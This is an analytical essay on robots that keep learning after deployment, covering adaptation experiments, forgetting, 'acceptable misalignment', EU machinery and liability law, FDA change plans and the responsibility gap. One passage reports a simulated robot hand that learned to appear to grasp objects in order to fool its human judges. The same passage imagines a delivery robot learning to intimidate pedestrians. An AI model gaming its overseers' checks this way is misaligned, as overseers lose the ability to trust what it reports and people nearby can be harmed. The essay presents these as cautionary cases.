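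*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a real four-legged robot. The researchers cut the range of the joints in one front leg to 30 per cent of normal or loaded the body with an extra five kilograms. The robot walked stably in both conditions with the adaptive controller, apart from occasional failures in extreme settings, but failed catastrophically with a controller that did not adapt. The researchers chose a version that estimates recognisable physical quantities, so a person can check what the robot has inferred about its own body. They averaged their results over ten trials, which is enough to show a large difference but not a low failure rate, since even ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

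Robot arms that run vision-language-action models are sensitive to much smaller changes. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), biased motors or misaligned joint sensors reduced an arm's success at moving a toy-like piece of corn from 100 per cent to between 0 and 20 per cent. Giving the system a record of its earlier attempts restored its success rate to 100 per cent. At inserting a tube, which demanded more precision, the unadapted arm succeeded 75 per cent of the time with sound hardware and almost never with the altered hardware. Adaptation raised its success rate with the altered hardware to 20 to 25 per cent after one attempt and 50 per cent after up to six.

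*RoboAda* (2026) leaves the network frozen and transforms the commands the network sends to the motors, to compensate for conditions such as a heavy load. This changes how the robot carries out a plan but not which plan it chooses, so it can neither correct nor cause a mistake such as taking a patient for laundry. All the experiments were in simulation.

The gains are less clear when the network itself keeps changing. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) updated two models as they worked, in a stress test that imitated faults such as a heavy payload. Success rates rose from 49.1 to 56.6 per cent for one model and from 41.7 to 44.2 per cent for the other. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) used a robot's prediction errors to decide when it should start learning again. The researchers weakened one joint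 of a simulated two-legged walker, and over ten runs it had mostly recovered after about two minutes of simulated time. It could not keep its balance at first, which illustrates Matthias's claim that machines which learn in use must also make errors in use. These falls were simulated, but a 90 kg humanoid that fell while relearning to walk could injure someone.

*Nine Trials to Recover* argues that, to make results like these convincing, researchers should report how many physical trials a recovery took, include failed trials in the count, and test the final method on cases they did not use to develop it. Its own benchmark scores each robot on whichever of two kinds of damage it handles worse, so that good results on an easy kind cannot hide poor results on a hard one. Few of the recent studies meet all these standards. But the present evidence suggests that controllers whose rules stay fixed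 in service can provide much of the benefit of adaptation, which weakens the case for letting the rules change.

### How further learning can make a robot worse

One version of the method in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* kept updating the network but used the network's own commands as the target, instead of what the arm had done. It succeeded 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for the model that did no extra learning. The difference may be noise, but the extra learning did not help. In the tests in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, a rival system with a short memory stopped improving after two attempts, because newer experience overwrote older experience and the arm repeated its past mistakes.

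Learning can also remove a skill that the robot still needs. Suppose the delivery robot estimates its own braking deceleration, b, and after each stop moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the value it has just measured. During a week of wet floors it learns that it slows at only 1 m/s², so it correctly begins to stop 4.1 metres from an approaching person. Then the floors dry and its braking improves to 2 m/s². After n dry stops, the estimate is

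b = 2 − 0.8ⁿ

After ten stops b is about 1.9, and the robot starts braking at about 2.5 metres. All ten updates were right for the floor the robot was on. But the next time somebody mops the corridor, the robot will start braking more than 1.5 metres too late.

Neural networks lose skills in a similar way, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same numbers for many skills, so training it on new examples changes numbers that the old skills depend on. Engineers can reduce the loss by mixing old examples into the new training. For the brakes, they could let the robot lengthen its stopping distance without approval but require a person to approve any shortening. The robot would then become increasingly cautious until somebody reset it, which is inconvenient but much safer.

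A robot may also learn exactly what its designers asked for and still do something they did not want. The researchers behind the six-legged robot sorted the gaits in their map by how much each foot touched the ground. They expected that no gait would work without the feet touching the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand by asking people to judge short video clips of it. The hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

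Both of these surprises happened in simulation, where somebody was watching and nobody could be hurt. A hospital might not notice a similar one. If the delivery robot learned from a score that rewarded fast trips and penalised contact, it might learn to drive straight at people because they jump aside. Its trips would get faster and it would still record no contact, but frail patients would become afraid to walk in the corridor. A filter around the learning controller would not stop this as long as the robot kept the required distance.

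### Open-ended learning and "acceptable misalignment"

In all these examples the robot has a specific task, such as walking or delivering medicines. A robot capable of open-ended learning is instead meant to learn as much as it can. Its designers reward it for novelty, surprise or improved skills, and it sets itself new goals to practise. *Acceptable Misalignment*, by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), is the most thorough recent discussion of how to deploy such a robot responsibly. They admit that this much freedom is far from what industry wants, but they expect some of the techniques to be useful where nobody can specify the tasks or surroundings in advance, such as in a home.

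One way to deal with such robots is to give them human values, so that even their unforeseen actions will be acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice, and that robots will sometimes do things people find unacceptable. Building a robot that is a moral agent in its own right may require something like artificial consciousness, and its values might still differ from ours. Giving an ordinary robot a set of values raises four problems. Somebody needs the authority to choose the values. A short list leaves a lot of room for interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. People's values change. And engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions and background assumptions.

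This argument is more about values than about learning. A robot that has stopped learning faces the same four problems, since people will still disagree about how close it should come to a grieving family. Disputes about values also don't explain why a robot might break someone's hip, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't. For physical harm, a simpler point in the paper is more persuasive. An open-ended robot's abilities depend on what it has learned, which depends on places and tasks that its designers never saw.

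Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when the remaining risk, after all the safety measures, is acceptable. They give three conditions:

1. The risk is *limited*. There are credible limits on the harm, taking into account its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could add up.
2. The risk is *justified*. This depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and whether those affected can obtain protection or compensation.
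3. The judgement is *modifiable*. People can revise it when circumstances change.

They explain the third condition with the example of a playground. Its designers may have made falls safe, but as summers get hotter, children have begun to burn themselves on the equipment, so somebody has to check the playground again.

To meet these conditions, they would introduce a robot in four stages. Developers first make it robust and give it an appearance that matches its abilities, for example by removing eyes that cannot see. A group of experts then decides where it may work, and may refuse to deploy it at all. Next, an organisation such as a hospital, school or factory lets it learn by supervised trial and error, and works out an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that it may acquire. Private owners may have one only after these three stages, and some robots might require a licence, as some exotic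 pets do.

### Applying the test before deployment

A hospital could apply parts of this test before the robot arrives. It can find out whether staff will be able to stop the robot and restore an earlier version of its software, who will be exposed, and whether those people have had any say. It can also measure the robot's weight, speed and strength.

The first condition is hard to check for the learned behaviour itself. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals, which "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". We don't know what a dog will do next, but we know roughly what dogs can and cannot do. Learning will not make the delivery robot's motors stronger, so we can still rely on the limits set by its body, but it can get the robot past limits set by its surroundings. A dog that learns to open a gate becomes a danger to people on the other side, and a robot that learns to open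 doors could enter rooms that nobody considered when they approved it.

The paper warns against relying on imagined scenarios because nobody knows how probable they are, yet its method has the experts list possible incidents and assess the likelihood and severity of each. The paper acknowledges that the list will miss some incidents, and it sets no level at which a risk counts as limited, so two groups of experts could examine the same robot and disagree without either making a mistake.

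The order of the stages is also questionable. The hospital or school has to discover which learned behaviours are harmful while the robot is working there, so patients and schoolchildren may encounter the robot before anyone has defined the envelope. Organisations supervise robots better than households would, but an industrial site with trained adult workers, which the paper also allows, would be a much better place to begin than a hospital or school.

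Before deployment, the test is more useful for rejecting robots than for approving them. If a robot is strong enough to kill and nobody can undo what it has learned, experts can reject it without a trial. If it passes, they have learned mainly that the hospital can monitor it and reverse its own decision, which would not help a patient who is already injured.

### What EU law allows

Safety engineers were wary of learning machines long before legislators were. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults, because such systems reconfigure themselves while running. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*,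 and a healthcare software developer said the team had made a similar choice without being told to, cutting functions to make the system more predictable, though six interviews are too few to show how common this is.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) permits learning within limits and applies to machinery from 20 January 2027. It would cover a hospital delivery robot or a factory arm, but it excludes weapons, military machinery and ordinary motor vehicles, so robotaxis fall under other rules.

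The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year. A separate rule requires all machines to have a log of safety software versions that goes back five years.

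Another rule for all machines matters even more for learning. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". Read strictly, this would stop the delivery robot from adjusting its own braking distance, and it is hard to see how a manufacturer could prove that no change to a steering network could be hazardous. The practical solution is to put the safety functions in a fixed layer and let the robot learn only within the limits that layer sets. For example, the robot might learn that the east corridor is quicker after lunch, but the monitor that brakes for people would not change.

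The limit on task and movement is clear but coarse. It would keep the delivery robot out of a ward that is not on its map, but would not stop it from learning to intimidate people in the corridors where it is allowed to drive. The one-year record may also be too short for slow changes, since an inspector who notices a problem after 18 months might no longer have the data from when it began.

The regulation also applies a foreseeability test to learning. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess hazards that are already foreseeable as part of the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. This makes sense for a robot that learns new routes, but if a robot is meant to learn as much as possible, its intended evolution could be almost anything. The manufacturer could then satisfy the wording with a short list of hazards that missed the important ones.

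### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour", yet according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an outside body must assess any safety component that has such behaviour and uses machine learning. Suppose a factory arm has a camera whose neural network detects people and stops the arm. The network learned from photographs before the sale and has not changed since. If it counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer has to pay for an outside assessment. Otherwise, it is treated as an ordinary device for detecting people, which the manufacturer may be able to assess itself by following recognised standards.

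Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models do count. In its view, the regulation covers a system's capacity for learned, adaptive behaviour, and the risk comes from how machine learning works, regardless of when the learning happens. Unlike a conventional safety switch, a trained network can respond to patterns it has never seen. Intertek is a testing and certification company, so it would gain business from this reading.

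The regulation's text gives some support to the narrower reading. The manufacturer must assess how the machine's behaviour may evolve after it goes on sale, and a frozen network doesn't evolve after that. The regulation also refers to components with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". If every trained network were self-evolving, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing. But the EU's general AI Act explicitly mentions systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market, and legislators could have used the same words here if they had wanted the narrower meaning.

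Apart from the wording, there is a good reason to treat frozen networks differently from those that learn in use. A frozen network's test results stay valid as long as the network and its surroundings stay the same, even if the network is opaque, whereas a network that learns in use can invalidate its results within a day. If both need the same outside assessment, manufacturers have less reason to freeze their models.

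An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), makes the machinery regulation the main source of technical rules for AI that performs safety functions in machines. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves the passages on self-evolving behaviour unchanged, so it does not settle whether robots should keep learning in service. It requires the European Commission to add requirements modelled on the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore have to meet the machinery regulation's own safety rules up to 18 months before they have to meet the new requirements.

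### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices whose software will change. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device. In its December 2024 guidance on devices with AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, which is still required for any other significant change.

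A hospital could ask the supplier of its delivery robot for a similar plan, even though the robot is not a medical device. Engineers might retrain the recognition network once a month to include new equipment. Before installing a new version, they would have to show that it still detected people lying under blankets in all 300 staged scenes, the number that the 3/n rule requires for a miss rate below 1 per cent. They would need fresh scenes from time to time, because a network can improve on a familiar test without improving at anything else.

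This suits fleet updates very well. The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that software makes automatically, but the frequency of the changes then becomes a problem. Suppose each change has a one-in-1,000 chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. With 12 changes a year, the chance of at least one such fault is about 1.2 per cent. If the robot changes its rules after each of its 100 daily encounters, the chance is

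1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10 per cent every day. A tiny adjustment is probably less risky than a full retraining, so the comparison is too harsh on continuous learning. But the risk per change would have to be about 3,000 times smaller for the yearly totals to be equal, and nobody could run 300 staged scenes after every encounter to check.

EU machinery law has no equivalent procedure, though it leaves some room for planned changes. Under the regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if, among other things, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. The AI Act goes further for systems that keep learning, by not counting changes that the provider determined in advance, at the first assessment, as substantial modifications. The 2026 amendment tells the Commission to carry some of the AI Act's provisions over into the machinery rules, but not this one, so manufacturers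 will have to wait to see whether the Commission adds it anyway.

A plan can cover only changes that somebody has thought of, so it effectively rules out open-ended learning. It also makes the robot slower to improve. With monthly updates, the delivery robot might call a porter about the new trolley once a day for a month, which at five minutes a call takes two and a half hours of staff time. Testing each change before it affects patients is well worth that time. A rover with a broken wheel or a search robot with a damaged leg can't wait a month. For these robots, it makes more sense to prepare a map of alternative movements in advance, remove any dangerous ones, and let the robot choose among the rest.

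## Who answers for harm that nobody foresaw

Suppose the hospital lets its delivery robot keep learning, and over several months it learns that soft obstacles give way when pushed. One night it pushes a patient who has collapsed under a blanket and breaks her hip. No engineer wrote a rule about pushing soft things, the hospital followed the manual, and the porter on duty was two floors away. The patient wants to know who is to blame and who will pay for her care. Much of the dispute about unpredictable robots comes from treating these two separate questions as one.

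### Matthias's argument

The best-known case for saying that nobody is to blame comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a paper published in 2004. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. We can fairly blame someone for harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. When a machine changes its own rules in use, its makers and operators cannot predict some of what it does, so they do not control it.
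3. Nobody else controls it either.
4. So for some of the harm that such machines cause, we cannot fairly blame anybody.
5. Society must therefore give up these machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

The first premise fits ordinary products well. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because you had no reason to expect it.

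Matthias then describes two Mars rovers. A technician on Earth steers the first one through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. We would blame nobody, and society would share the cost. The second rover steers itself. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the ground with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover based its decision on experience it gained on Mars.

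Matthias gives another example based on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which went on sale in 1999 and could learn words and new ways of moving. He imagines a more advanced version that adjusts its walk to save its battery and learns that galloping uses the least power. It gallops around the flat, runs into a small child and injures him. Is the manufacturer responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody?

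On this account, makers lose control gradually. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can find and correct each mistake. If she trains a neural network, testing is her only way to judge what it has learned, and she loses that check too if the machine keeps learning in use. When a computer evolves a program, no human even writes the code.

Makers usually still have statistics on how their machines perform. Matthias dismisses these in a footnote, because knowing that "97% of elevators" perform almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error in a particular case. That standard is very demanding, since we hold a surgeon responsible for recommending an operation even though she knows only how often it fails.

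In another footnote, Matthias discusses a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. It is hard to see why, since the injured child's parents would make the same complaint about being sold a toy that could teach itself to run.

### Whether society could give up such machines

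Matthias calls giving up learning machines unrealistic. He argues that machines with simple, checkable programs cannot handle some important tasks, such as planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis. He writes that leaving such tasks undone does not seem acceptable "to most citizens today". He cites no survey and does not weigh the benefits of using learning machines for any of these tasks against the harm they might do.

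Some of his examples support the premise better than others. The Mars rover is hard to replace but endangers nobody. The robot dog injures a child, but families could easily do without a toy that learns to gallop. His hardest case is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no experienced pathologist. It is needed there, and a false diagnosis can do serious harm, but its makers could train it once and then stop it from learning further.

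Society can also make the gap smaller without giving up the whole technology. Manufacturers can freeze a network before sale, and many robots with fixed rules still adapt well. They can also restrict where and how a machine works. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes automated driving systems that work only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. These cars do less than their makers would like, but people evidently accept these limits.

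Matthias was probably right if "unrealistic" means only that companies will keep selling learning machines. But that prediction doesn't excuse a company that had a safer design available.

### Why a learning robot comes without a guarantee

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, agree that makers may be unable to predict exactly what a learning robot will do, and give more precise reasons. They begin with the mathematics of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which seems to offer a guarantee. It studies when a learner will very likely learn a rule that is seldom wrong.

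Suppose the delivery robot must learn to tell people from laundry. It has n labelled examples and picks, from M possible rules, one that fits them all. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a particular bad rule fits all n examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the same calculation as for a clean safety record. But any of the M rules might fit by luck, so the chance of ending up with a bad one is at most

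M · (1 − ε)ⁿ

With a million possible rules and ε at 1 per cent, about 1,700 examples bring this below 5 per cent. A single rule that engineers had fixed in advance would need only about 300.

Marino and Tamburrini explain why a manufacturer could rarely print such a result in a manual. The theory assumes that one of the available rules is close to the right one, which nobody can check in image recognition. It often assumes that every training label is correct. Like conformal prediction, it requires new cases to come from the same source as the examples. It also limits only how often the robot is wrong, not how much damage its errors cause.

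Engineers more often test a trained system on examples kept out of its training. A good score can still mislead them because of overfitting, in which a system learns accidental features of its training examples. In one experiment Marino and Tamburrini cite, overfitting cut the accuracy of an early learning method by 10 to 25 per cent on most of five tasks. The test is good evidence only if its examples represent the robot's future work, which engineers have to assume. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying such assumptions the problem of induction.

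That problem also affects bridges and medicines, and a hospital cannot prove that a porter who has been reliable will be reliable tomorrow. Makers therefore cannot promise that a robot will behave well, but they may still be able to estimate the risk, and that may be all the knowledge that responsibility requires.

### Liability without blame

Marino and Tamburrini think the first premise of the argument for a gap is mistaken. Control may be necessary for moral blame, but courts have long made people pay for harm they did not control. Pet owners pay for damage done by their animals, factory owners for damage done by their workers, and producers for damage to consumers. The last case rests on the maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, roughly "whoever takes the benefits bears the losses". In such cases society has to decide which kinds of damage to tolerate and who will compensate the victims,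 and it can do this without finding a culprit.

This answers the patient's question about her bills but leaves open her question about blame. Marino and Tamburrini more or less accept this, since they say the gap concerns only moral responsibility. Their examples are also less uniform than they suggest, because one is parents who fail to educate or supervise their children properly, which is a fault. And the maxim doesn't identify a single payer for the broken hip, because the manufacturer profits from selling the robot, the hospital saves on wages, and other patients get their medicines sooner.

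### Blame for deciding to use the robot

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that somebody is usually to blame when an autonomous machine causes harm. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she is responsible for the injury because she knew she might have a seizure, weighed the risk and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible if it kills civilians, and the owner of a self-driving car is responsible if it hits a cyclist.

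Neither of them can know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident to expect. By this reasoning, the robot dog's manufacturer only had to foresee that a robot free to change its walk might go faster and hit someone, not that it would gallop. This reply is convincing for most physical robots, because a heavy moving machine can injure people in only a few ways.

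It is hard to decide how broadly to describe a "kind" of harm. "The robot injures someone" is foreseeable for every robot, so that description would excuse nobody. "The car drags a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown into its path" is so specific that almost any company could claim surprise, as Cruise's staff did. The chapter gives no rule for choosing between such descriptions. According to the chapter, a gap may also remain when the consequences really are unforeseeable.

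Blaming people for deciding to deploy a robot is also a problem, because taking a reasonable risk is not usually wrong. If the delivery robot injures fewer patients than porters did, the hospital made a good decision, and it seems odd to blame it when a patient is injured. The chapter avoids this problem by defining a responsible person as a fair *candidate* for punishment, who may deserve none. That makes its conclusion easier to accept, but weaker. The chapter also names the user as the most obvious culprit, although a family that buys a robot dog knows far less about it than the company that designed it.

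The chapter adds that a gap in responsibility might not matter much. Engineers can often stop a fault from recurring without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm a victim's dignity when there is no culprit. Cruise's recall after the dragging accident was one such correction. But a company has less reason to look for faults if it faces no consequences for its mistakes, and a funeral does not provide for the victim's family.

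### What negligence law counts as foreseeable

Burton and colleagues describe negligence in English law, which they consider typical of common-law countries. Someone who sues must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and the type of harm must have been foreseeable. The patient would not have to show that anybody foresaw this robot pushing her on that night.

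A manufacturer may still take a known risk if the product is as safe as it can be at reasonable cost and the danger is not far out of proportion to the product's social benefits. The claimant has to show that the manufacturer should have recognised the risk by the time it released the product, for example by proving that its tests were inadequate. If the robot was safe when it was sold and the manufacturer had no reason to expect it to become dangerous, the claim fails, although the manufacturer may later have a duty to recall it.

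The range of harms that count as foreseeable changes as an industry learns. Autonomy Global (2026) points out that courts and insurers may use safety standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for autonomous mobile robots, as benchmarks even where the standards are not binding. Once a standard describes a hazard, a manufacturer can hardly claim not to have anticipated it. But standards can also protect manufacturers, because compliance is generally evidence of reasonable care.

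Burton and colleagues identify a gap in compensation unrelated to prediction. If a porter carelessly knocks a patient over, the hospital has to pay even if it chose and trained the porter well. This rule, called vicarious liability, requires a person who has committed a legal wrong, and a robot is not a legal person. A hospital that replaces porters with robots may therefore save on compensation as well as wages, even if the robots are more dangerous.

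One proposal is a statute that would treat a robot as if it were a person, but only for deciding who is liable for harm it causes. Its user would pay wherever an employer would have paid for the same harm by an employee. A patient injured by a hospital robot would then have somebody to sue. But judges would need a standard for deciding when a robot had been careless, and a careful human porter is not an obvious model, because a robot may make mistakes that no porter would make and still injure fewer people.

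### Product liability for machines that learn

In product liability, the court examines the product and not the manufacturer's conduct, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Under an introductory recital in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour"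 should remain liable for the harm, which is almost exactly the case of the galloping dog.

The directive also restricts an old defence, which normally lets manufacturers escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Burton and colleagues saw this defence as a serious obstacle under the British version of the 1985 rules, because learned behaviour often does arise after the sale. Under the new directive, manufacturers cannot use it if the defect comes from software within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can supply updates. If further learning changes a product substantially, it counts as a new product from that moment, and the ten-year period for claims restarts.

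A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of sale or while the product was under its control, was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a manufacturer can be liable even if its own engineers did not foresee the defect. EU member states may keep existing national rules that exclude this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them.

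How this defence will work for learning robots depends on what counts as the defect. If the defect is the habit of pushing soft obstacles, the manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered it before the robot acquired it. If the defect is the robot's freedom to acquire dangerous habits, specialists have known about it for decades, and Matthias's paper would be good evidence against the manufacturer. The recital on unexpected behaviour favours the second reading, but courts have not yet decided.

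Opaque software also makes defects hard to prove, so the European Union has eased the burden on claimants. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, if the product violates a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. A robot without the logs that machinery law requires would violate such a requirement. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

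Germany has taken significant steps to turn the directive into national law, while Spain is at an early stage, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old rules will govern older products for about ten more years. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

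### The delivery robot under each rule

Under a fault rule, the patient with the broken hip might first sue the hospital. It is foreseeable that a robot could hit a patient, but the hospital followed the manual, so she would have to name something it should have done differently, such as acting on earlier reports that the robot was pushing laundry bags. She would have a good case against the manufacturer if its engineers had never tested the robot with a person under a blanket. But if they had run 300 such tests before the sale, and the robot had stopped every time and learned to push only later, they could say that they had taken reasonable care. Her lawyer could answer that it was careless to let a robot change its rules about touching people. If the court rejected that argument, she would bear the loss.

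Under the directive, she would sue the manufacturer and probably win, because the public can expect a hospital robot not to push people who are lying on the floor. The manufacturer could not argue that the defect arose after the sale, since it could still update the software. Its 300 tests would not excuse it either. If the hospital had retrained the robot without the manufacturer's consent and changed it substantially, the hospital might count as the manufacturer and have to pay.

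Some victims would still get nothing. Suppose a visitor steps out of a doorway one metre ahead of the robot, which brakes correctly but bumps into him and breaks his wrist. A court might decide that the robot was as safe as anyone could expect and therefore not defective, so there would be no liability under the directive. He would be covered only by a stricter rule that made the owner or manufacturer pay for every injury.

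A small calculation shows why liability of this kind does not depend on foreseeing particular accidents. Suppose the robot meets 36,500 obstacles a year, injures someone in one encounter in 100,000, and each injury costs €60,000 in compensation. The expected yearly cost is

36,500 × (1/100,000) × €60,000 = €21,900

An insurer can charge a premium on that basis without knowing which patient the robot will hit or why. To set the premium, it needs the statistics that Matthias considers useless for assigning responsibility. The manufacturer also has a reason to make the robot safer, since halving the injury rate would save almost €11,000 per robot each year.

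This works badly when nobody can estimate the rate, as with a robot that may learn almost anything. It also works badly when one fault affects a whole fleet and the claims exceed what the manufacturer owns. The directive allows, but does not require, national schemes to compensate victims of insolvent companies.

### A reason to restrict robots or to change compensation

For civilian robots, the responsibility gap is mainly a reason to improve the rules on compensation. Banning the delivery robot would spare patients the risk of an uncompensated injury, but it would also deprive them of the robot's benefits, even if the robot were safer than the porters. Making the manufacturer pay injured patients deals with the unfair loss directly. It also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to make the robot more predictable, for example by freezing its network or fitting a fixed limit on force.

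Some legislators want to go further than product liability. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the podcast host and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. By late October, lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has acted on its own with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that helps people harmed by AI systems obtain evidence, lets courts presume causation unless the defendant disproves it, and allows victims to sue liability insurers directly (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

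People chose what the robot could learn and where it would work, and if they chose badly, the injured patient can blame them for that. If they chose well, her injury is an accident, like the loss of the first Mars rover, and society already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault.

Some of the harm robots do is irreversible, which is a better reason to restrict them than the difficulty of deciding who is responsible. It applies just as strongly when it is clear who is responsible. Weapons are a separate case because the ICRC's demand for predictable effects is based on a commander's duty to judge an attack before it begins, and compensating victims afterwards cannot fulfil that duty.
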